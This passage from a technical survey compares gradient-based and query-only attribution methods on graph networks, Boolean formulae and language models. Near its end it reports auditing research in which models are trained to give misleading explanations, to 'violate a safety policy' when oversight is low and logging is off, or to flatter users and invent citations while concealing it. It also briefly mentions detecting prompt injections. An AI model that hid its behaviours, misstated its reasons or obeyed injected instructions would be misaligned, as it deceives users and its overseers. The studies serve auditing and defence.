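Integrated Gradients was perfect on 11 motifs and Shapley Value Sampling on two. The plain gradient failed on these networks because of saturation. The errors of Shapley Value Sampling were more common for large motifs and became rarer with more samples, so they come at least partly from a limited budget. (GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, which the paper calls perturbation-based, did far worse, but they are not query-only methods. PGExplainer, for example, reads the network's internal representations.)

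Integrated Gradients makes errors for a different reason, which using more steps would not fix. In one molecule with motif 4, a nitrogen atom is bonded to four carbons, one of which is outside the motif. Integrated Gradients scales all atoms and bonds by $\alpha$. The signal from each carbon is a product of three scaled values, so a unit that detects four carbons outputs $4\alpha^3 - 3$ when this is positive, which happens above $\alpha = 0.909$. In that range, a slightly stronger signal from any of the four carbons can raise the final output, so the outside carbon gets credit even though removing it completely leaves the prediction unchanged. GEEX would have the same problem because it queries the same path, but a method that only switches atoms fully on or off should not.

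Matuszek and colleagues also built a second network for motif 12 that makes the same predictions on real molecules but passes redundant signals between neighbouring atoms. Integrated Gradients assigned credit perfectly on the original network but spread it to the wrong atoms on the new one. This is compatible with implementation invariance, which applies only to networks with identical outputs for all inputs, including the partly scaled molecules on the path Integrated Gradients uses.

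Both gradient-based and query-only methods did poorly on a network with a more common architecture. The network detects molecules that contain both fluorine and a carbon-oxygen double bond. The chance that a relevant atom outranked an irrelevant one was 79 percent for the plain gradient, 71 percent for Integrated Gradients and 65 percent for Shapley Value Sampling. The network represents oxygen as a vector of zeros, which is also the baseline, so replacing oxygen with the baseline changes nothing. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values therefore both give oxygen a score of zero.

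In the 14 main networks, removal tests cause no distribution shift, because setting an atom's features to zero has exactly the same effect as leaving the atom out. Matuszek and colleagues prove that the correct explanation then gets the best possible removal scores. The output drops from 1 to 0 when the motif is removed and stays at 1 when only the motif is kept. But an explanation that names every atom gets the same scores. A good removal score here is therefore necessary for a correct explanation, but it is sufficient only if the test also rewards small explanations.

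Matuszek and colleagues warn against using their benchmark to declare one explainer better than another. Hand-set networks can show that an error is possible, but not how often it occurs in trained networks.

### Boolean formulae

Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, trained neural networks to reproduce random logical formulae with 3 to 10 variables. They took each variable's degree of responsibility as the correct answer. This is $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other variables that must change before changing this one flips the result. In "true or true", changing one variable alone doesn't flip the result, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. In "false or false" it does, so each has a responsibility of 1.

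The table gives the distance between the attributions and the responsibilities for formulae with 10 variables, where 0 is a perfect match. B-ReX is the query-only method that the paper introduces.

| Method | Needs | Only "and" and "or" | Also "not" and "exclusive or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | outputs | 0.046 | 0.072 |
| Integrated Gradients | gradients | 0.075 | 0.105 |
| Plain gradient | gradients | 0.146 | 0.122 |
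| Shapley Value Sampling | outputs | 0.175 | 0.269 |
| KernelSHAP | outputs | 0.206 | 0.303 |

B-ReX has an advantage because it is designed to estimate responsibility, while the other methods estimate something else. The difference is large for "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two variables is true. With true as 1 and false as 0, it equals $(x_1 - x_2)^2$, the function from the cancellation example. If both variables are true and the baseline is false, each has a Shapley value of 0 but a responsibility of 1. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues blame the poor Shapley results on sampling, but for this formula even exact Shapley values would score badly.

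Sampling error probably also contributed, because the methods ran at their software's default settings. In a related test on an "and" formula, Shapley Value Sampling identified exactly the right variables in 88 percent of cases and KernelSHAP in only 7 percent, although both estimate Shapley values. The networks have 12 inputs, so 4,096 queries would have given the exact values.

B-ReX did worse than the plain gradient on a formula that joins two "exclusive or" pairs with "and", finding the right variables in 64 percent of cases compared with 77 percent.

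### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

To isolate the effect of access, a comparison of gradients and queries would have to keep four things the same.

When a query-only method is compared with a white-box method, both should estimate the same quantity. GEEX should be compared with smoothed Integrated Gradients at the same noise width, and a Shapley estimator with exact Shapley values. Otherwise, the difference in what the methods estimate can affect the result more than the difference in access. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

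Both methods should use the same baseline, meaning the values that replace absent features. If the test removes features, it should use that baseline too. A second run with a different baseline would show how much the result depends on this choice.

Gradient-based and query-only methods should get the same amount of computation, counting a gradient as about three queries. Measuring accuracy at several compute budgets is more informative than reporting a single score, because it separates errors that shrink with more queries from errors that remain.

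If the query-only method scores superpixels, the gradient-based attributions should be summed over the same superpixels before they are ranked. This also removes most of the advantage that smooth maps have in retraining tests.

Agarwal and colleagues' comparison of C-LIME with SmoothGrad came close to this design, but it used only networks with at most 15 inputs. A natural next experiment for photographs would be to run GEEX and smoothed Integrated Gradients on Swin-T with equal compute and score both with KAFT-C and |RAFT-C|.

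## Do the findings hold for language models?

Unlike an image classifier, a language model generates text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. The user first has to choose a number to explain, decide which parts of the prompt to remove, and check that the interface returns the values needed for the calculation.

### Which output?

The simplest choice is the probability of a single token, such as "yes" in reply to a yes-or-no question. For a longer answer, the user can multiply the probabilities of all its tokens to get the probability that the model generates exactly that answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) keeps the original answer fixed and computes how its probability changes when parts of the prompt are removed. To explain one sentence of the answer, it multiplies only the probabilities of that sentence's tokens, given everything the model wrote before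 it.

Keeping the earlier text fixed can hide the influence of the prompt. Suppose a model adds up three prices, writes "The total is 42 euros" and concludes that a budget of 40 euros is too small. Once the total is written, the conclusion hardly depends on the prices, so they get almost no attribution. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) links attributions across the generated text to trace the prompt's influence through the intermediate steps. In one set of tests that replaced prompt sentences in order of attribution, the linked attributions beat the unlinked ones in all 40 comparisons, by 11 percent on average.

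### What does the interface return?

A query-only method needs a number for every altered prompt, and this is harder to get from some interfaces than from others.

| The interface returns | What a user can explain | Queries per altered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| the probability of any text the user supplies | a whole answer or any sentence in it | 1 |
| probabilities of the likeliest next tokens | a one-token answer, while it stays on the list | 1 |
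| generated text only | how often an answer recurs, or how similar new answers are to it | 1 or more |

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can compute the probability it assigns to any text. Commercial interfaces differ in what they return, and a provider can change this from one model to the next, so users have to check each model.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) explained an answer by GPT-4o mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, in *SPEX*. They gave it a trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, and asked whether the statement "you should not pull the lever" is true or false. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1 percent of the time. The answer is a single word, so they could use the model's score for "true" as the output to explain.

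A user who sees only generated text has to repeat queries or accept noise. Measuring a frequency of 92.1 percent with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 730 answers. However, an attribution does not need a precise value for every altered prompt. A linear fit can use one answer per prompt, recorded as 1 or 0, because the errors average out over the prompts, as they do with a classifier that returns only labels.

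Counting exact repeats fails for long answers. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer recurs only about once in 190 attempts. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) therefore uses a second model to score whether the new text implies the original sentence. This requires only text, but the second model's mistakes also affect the score.

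### Which features, and what replaces them?

Features can be words, sentences or whole documents. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly use sentences as features and delete them. Kang and colleagues replace the words they remove with a mask token, a placeholder for a hidden word. ReAgent, a method described in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), replaces a token with plausible alternatives and records the change in the probability of the next token.

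The objection about unfamiliar inputs also applies to text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires that a faithful attribution predict what happens when someone alters the input, and that the model's training have covered inputs altered in this way. The paper argues that gradient methods fail the first requirement, because they measure sensitivity to tiny changes, and that perturbation methods fail the second.

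The severity of the second failure depends on the features. A news article with a few sentences removed still reads like an article, but a review with half its words masked resembles little of a language model's training data. A model's owner can also make the model give misleading answers to unusual queries.

### ContextCite's sparse linear fit

Often only a few sentences in a long prompt matter for a given statement. ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, relies on this to save queries:

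1. Split the context into $d$ sources, usually sentences, and delete each one with probability one half.
2. Compute the probability $p$ of the original answer given the remaining text, and convert it to a logit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
3. Repeat this for $n$ random selections. Let $v_k$ record which sources selection $k$ keeps, and let $g_k$ be the resulting logit.
4. Fit a linear model by minimising

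$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(g_k - b - w^\top v_k\big)^2 + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}|w_j| .$$

The weights $w_j$ are the attributions. The second term penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero, a technique called LASSO. In one of the paper's examples, 32 queries are enough for a context of 98 sentences, even though an ordinary linear fit would have 99 unknowns and only 32 equations.

A linear model is more plausible for the logit than for the probability. Suppose two sentences add 3 and 2 to a logit that is $-3$ without them. The answer's probability is 0.88 with both sentences, 0.50 with only the first, 0.27 with only the second and 0.05 with neither. Deleting the first sentence lowers the probability by 0.61 and deleting the second lowers it by 0.38. These drops add up to 0.99, but deleting both sentences lowers the probability by only 0.83. The drops in the logit are 3 and 2, and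 deleting both sentences lowers it by exactly their sum, 5.

Without the penalty, and with enough queries, the weights would converge to the Banzhaf value, which counts all sets of the other features equally. LIME's weights have the same target when all masks count equally. The Banzhaf value can differ from the Shapley value and does not always satisfy completeness.

ContextCite can be used to find prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document to take control of the model's answer. In experiments with successful injections, both handwritten and automatically optimised, it ranked the injected text first more than 95 percent of the time.

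### Interactions between words

A linear fit gives each feature one number, which can't capture how words change each other's meaning. Kang and colleagues report that, for the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", such methods give "never" and "fails" separate positive attributions and do not show that the two words are positive only as a pair.

Their method, SPEX, writes the output as a sum over combinations of features. For the sentiment classifier that returned 0.50 for an empty text, 0.40 for "not", 0.10 for "bad" and 0.70 for "not bad", let $s_1$ be 1 if "not" is present and $-1$ if it is absent, and define $s_2$ in the same way for "bad". Then

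$$f = 0.425 + 0.125\,s_1 - 0.025\,s_2 + 0.175\,s_1 s_2 .$$

The last term, the interaction, has the largest effect. The best linear fit omits it, so it predicts 0.525 for "not bad" instead of 0.70 and explains only 35 percent of the variance in the four outputs.

With $n$ features there are $2^n$ such terms, but in practice few of them are large. SPEX finds them as follows:

1. Build masks from eight random switches, each of which turns a random half or so of the features on or off. This gives 256 masks.
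2. Transform the 256 outputs into 256 sums, each of which adds up a random group of terms. Because few terms are large, many sums contain only one.
3. Query the model again with the same masks after switching a fixed set of features. A term changes sign if it includes an odd number of the switched features. After several such shifts, the pattern of signs identifies the term, in the way that check digits locate an error in a transmitted message.
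4. Subtract the terms found so far and search the remaining sums. Three independent sets of switches help to separate terms that fall into the same sum.

The number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, but it is already about 20,000 for 100 features, according to *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). By the same formula, 1,000 features would take about 30,000.

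ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many queries as SPEX for equally accurate explanations. It queries the model with random masks and fits gradient-boosted trees to its outputs. These are a series of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of the previous ones. ProxySPEX then extracts the interaction terms from the trees and keeps the largest, about 200 in the paper's examples. Trees suit this task because when an interaction is large, the effects of its parts tend to be large too. When Butler and colleagues removed one feature from a large term, the remaining term was also among the largest more than 80 percent of the time.

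The experiments used budgets of 2 to 8 times $n\log_2 n$ queries, where $n$ is the number of input features. That is 1,300 to 5,300 queries for 100 features and 9,200 to 36,900 for a 512-word text. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted the model's outputs on randomly masked inputs about 15 to 25 percent better than LASSO. ProxySPEX kept improving with more queries, while LASSO levelled off.

This is compatible with ContextCite's success with 32 queries because the two papers mostly explain different features. Two of the datasets in *ProxySPEX* use single words as features, and a method that removes whole sentences can't detect an interaction between words, such as "never fails". Sentences can also interact. In HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, Butler and colleagues used sentences as features, and ProxySPEX again did better than LASSO. A user who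 wants to know which sentence led to a claim can therefore start with a small linear fit, but explaining how the words of a review or several facts interact can take thousands of queries.

### Few direct comparisons with gradients

Neither SPEX nor ProxySPEX was compared with a gradient method, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues included one as a baseline. They computed the gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to the vectors that represent a sentence's tokens, and used the gradient's size as the sentence's attribution. Their other baselines were attention weights, text similarity and deleting one sentence at a time.

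The experiment used two open-weight models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, and up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. One test deleted the one, three or five highest-ranked sentences and measured the drop in the answer's log-probability. Another measured how well the summed attributions predicted the effect of random deletions on the answer. With only 32 queries, ContextCite matched or beat all the baselines, and using 256 could improve its results further.

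This result favours queries, but the gradient baseline was weak, because the size of a gradient does not show whether a sentence supports the answer or counts against it. Integrated Gradients would have been a stronger baseline. If a gradient counts as three queries, 32 queries are equivalent to about ten gradients, enough for a coarse version of that method. The second test also favours ContextCite directly, because its linear model is trained to predict the effect of random deletions.

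For language models too, gradient-based explanations don't always need less compute than query-only ones. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) reports that a version of Integrated Gradients needs an amount of compute between that of LIME and that of SHAP.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a test that removes text in proportion to the attributions removes different amounts for different methods, because some methods spread attribution over many tokens and others concentrate it on a few. The scores partly reflect those amounts, so the paper controls how much information each method retains.

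Someone without access to the target model's weights might also compute attributions on a smaller open-weight model and assume they apply to the target. *AttriBoT* (2024) tested smaller stand-in models to reduce the compute needed for sentence deletion, and found that the smaller the model, the less its attributions matched the target's.

### Pando: models with known rules

The most direct evidence on what gradients add for language models comes from Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*. They trained hidden decision rules into 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, so the correct explanation of each decision is known.

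Each model makes a yes-or-no decision from ten fields, five binary and five numeric. The three scenarios are buying a car, choosing a film and violating a safety policy. The rule is a randomly drawn decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. In the policy scenario, for example, a model might violate the policy only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

Zhong and colleagues also varied how the models explain themselves. A third learned only the decisions. Another third also learned to give a correct reason, such as "yes, because logging = Off". The rest learned to cite a rule that shares no field with the true one.

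The test then runs in three steps:

1. Draw ten random inputs and record the model's decisions.
2. Give these to GPT-5.1, a much larger language model, with or without the output of an interpretability tool for the same ten inputs, and ask it to state the rule.
3. Have a separate model, GPT-4.1, apply the stated rule to 90 other inputs, and count how often it predicts the original model's decision.

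The gradient tool takes the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no", measures the size of that difference's gradient for each token, and adds up the sizes within each field. Relevance patching, or RelP, also passes the output back through the network, but it replaces the ordinary derivatives of some components with rules for dividing the output among their inputs. To get the model's own explanation, the researchers started its answer with "yes, because" or "no, because" and let it continue for ten tokens.

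The table gives average accuracy in percent. The 90 percent confidence intervals are about two points either way, but narrower for the nearest neighbour.

| Information beyond the ten decisions | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
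| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| None, but the learner assumes a tree | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |
| None, copying the most similar input | 65.1 | 64.7 | 66.0 |

Asking the models to explain themselves worked better than any white-box tool when their explanations were correct. When the models did not explain themselves, relevance patching raised accuracy by 4.7 points. Other white-box tools, which read the model's internal representations or trace its circuits, were never more than half a point better than the ten decisions alone.

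Gradients mainly helped to identify the right fields. Zhong and colleagues compared the fields in each stated rule with those in the true rule, using a score that is 100 when the two sets match. Without explanations from the model, relevance patching scored 78.4 and the ten decisions alone scored 61.6. Knowing the fields is not enough to predict decisions, because the rule also has thresholds. For rules with four fields, relevance patching led by 22.7 points on the fields but by only 3.6 on the decisions.

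### How much can internal access add?

Zhong and colleagues derive an upper limit on the benefit. Let $D$ be the recorded decisions, $V$ the model's own explanation, $W$ the output of the white-box tool, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's decision on it. The limit follows in four steps:

1. Without $W$, let $\eta$ be the probability of "yes" given $D$, $V$ and $X$. The best guess is the likelier decision, which is right with probability $\frac12 + |\eta - \frac12|$.
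2. Knowing $W$ changes the probability from $\eta$ to $\eta'$. The best accuracy therefore rises by at most the average of $|\eta' - \eta|$.
3. Pinsker's inequality limits this difference to $\sqrt{K/2}$, where $K$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart the two distributions over "yes" and "no" are.
4. The average of $K$ is the mutual information $I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)$, the information about the decision that $W$ adds to what is already known. This gives

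$$0 \le \mathrm{Acc}^*(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}^*(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)} ,$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}^*$ is the best accuracy that any predictor could reach.

If a correct explanation reveals the rule, or the user can query the model on every input of interest, $W$ adds no information and the limit is zero. Internal access can therefore help only when the queries and the explanation leave the decision uncertain. The measurements fit this. With three recorded decisions instead of ten, relevance patching led by about 10 points where explanations were absent or misleading, and the gap shrank as the number of decisions grew.

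However, the limit applies to the best possible predictor, which GPT-5.1 is not. A tool that only rearranged the ten decisions into a clearer table would add no information but might still help GPT-5.1 find the rule. A gain in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the tool provided information that wasn't already in the decisions.

The learner that assumes a tree shows that GPT-5.1 left some information unused. It draws 200,000 random trees, discards those that contradict any of the ten decisions, and predicts by a vote among the rest. Without explanations, it reached 77.1 percent, compared with 75.0 for GPT-5.1 on the same evidence. In the misleading condition, it reached 78.5 percent, almost the same as relevance patching at 78.7.

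The tree learner is given the kind of rule to look for, an advantage that an auditor of a real model would not have. Relevance patching also kept a lead of 2.6 and 3.1 points over the tree learner in the other two conditions. Such differences are hard to interpret, because the choice of models and inputs alone can shift a result by about two points. The tree learner does not use the explanations, yet its accuracy varied between 76.3 and 78.5 percent across the three conditions.

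### What the query-only agents could not do

*Pando* compares gradients with passive observation. The query-only agents received decisions on random inputs and could not choose their own. None of them used LIME, Shapley values or any other method that alters an input and queries the model again. An AI agent searching for better tools proposed changing the values of fields, but the researchers ruled this out because the test did not allow new or modified inputs.

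A user could learn a lot here by altering inputs. If the rule depends only on whether logging is on, the user can query one input, then change its ten fields one at a time. Only the change to logging reverses the decision, so 11 queries identify the field with certainty. A numeric field can take more queries, because a new value may fall on the same side of the threshold. Rules with several fields also take more, because a field may matter only for some values of the others.

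Zhong and colleagues used this approach to establish the correct answers. For each field, they drew 10,000 new values while holding the other fields fixed, and counted the field as relevant if the decision changed more than 1 percent of the time. This method needs only queries, and it recovered the fields in the hidden trees. The advantage of gradients in *Pando* is therefore that they reveal relevant fields from very few inputs.

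The budgets were also unequal in computation. If a gradient counts as three queries, ten gradients take about as much computation as 30 queries, while the agent without tools had only ten queries. This matters little to an auditor limited to ten queries, but it matters to one who can choose how to use computing time.

*ContextCite* found that a query-only method did better than gradients when it could alter the input and was tested on altered inputs. *Pando* found the reverse when no alterations were allowed and the tests used ordinary inputs. A comparison on the *Pando* models with, say, 30, 100 and 300 altered inputs would show how many queries a query-only method needs to match gradients.

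The models in *Pando* are also unusually simple. They have two billion parameters, their inputs list every relevant fact under its own name, and their rules use at most four of these facts. Gradients might help less when a decision depends on something the text only implies.

### Asking the model

Asking a model to explain its own decision takes less work than any other query-only method, since it needs only one extra query and no altered inputs. But in *Pando*, a misleading explanation led to worse predictions than no explanation.

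A user can check such an explanation against the model's other decisions. If "yes" and "no" are about equally common, a false rule about one unrelated field matches each decision about half the time, and matches all ten decisions only about once in a thousand cases. This may be why misleading explanations did so little damage, since GPT-5.1 received the ten decisions along with them. The check is weaker for an explanation that is vague or that names several factors without saying how they combine.

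*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* uses attributions as another check, comparing the features that matter for a model's decision with those that matter for its explanation. A variant of LIME that needs less compute made it possible to cover tens of thousands of examples, whereas an earlier method handled only about 100.

### Does AuditBench settle the question?

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that query-only tools did better than white-box tools at uncovering hidden behaviours in language models. They trained each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and not to admit it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses at its behaviour.

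With an ordinary chat interface, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0 percent. White-box tools helped on some models and hurt on others. On the models hardest to audit, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

These results do not show whether queries can replace gradients in an attribution, because none of the white-box tools was a gradient attribution. They included sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler features, and steering vectors, which push that activity in a chosen direction. The task also differed, because the investigator first had to find out which inputs produce strange outputs.

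*AuditBench* does support two narrower conclusions. First, access to internals is not useful in itself, since sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which reads predictions from a network's intermediate layers, provided little benefit, as in *Pando*. Second, the three best tools needed more than a chat window. They required an interface that lets the user write the start of the model's reply, have the model write the user's next message, or omit the chat format.
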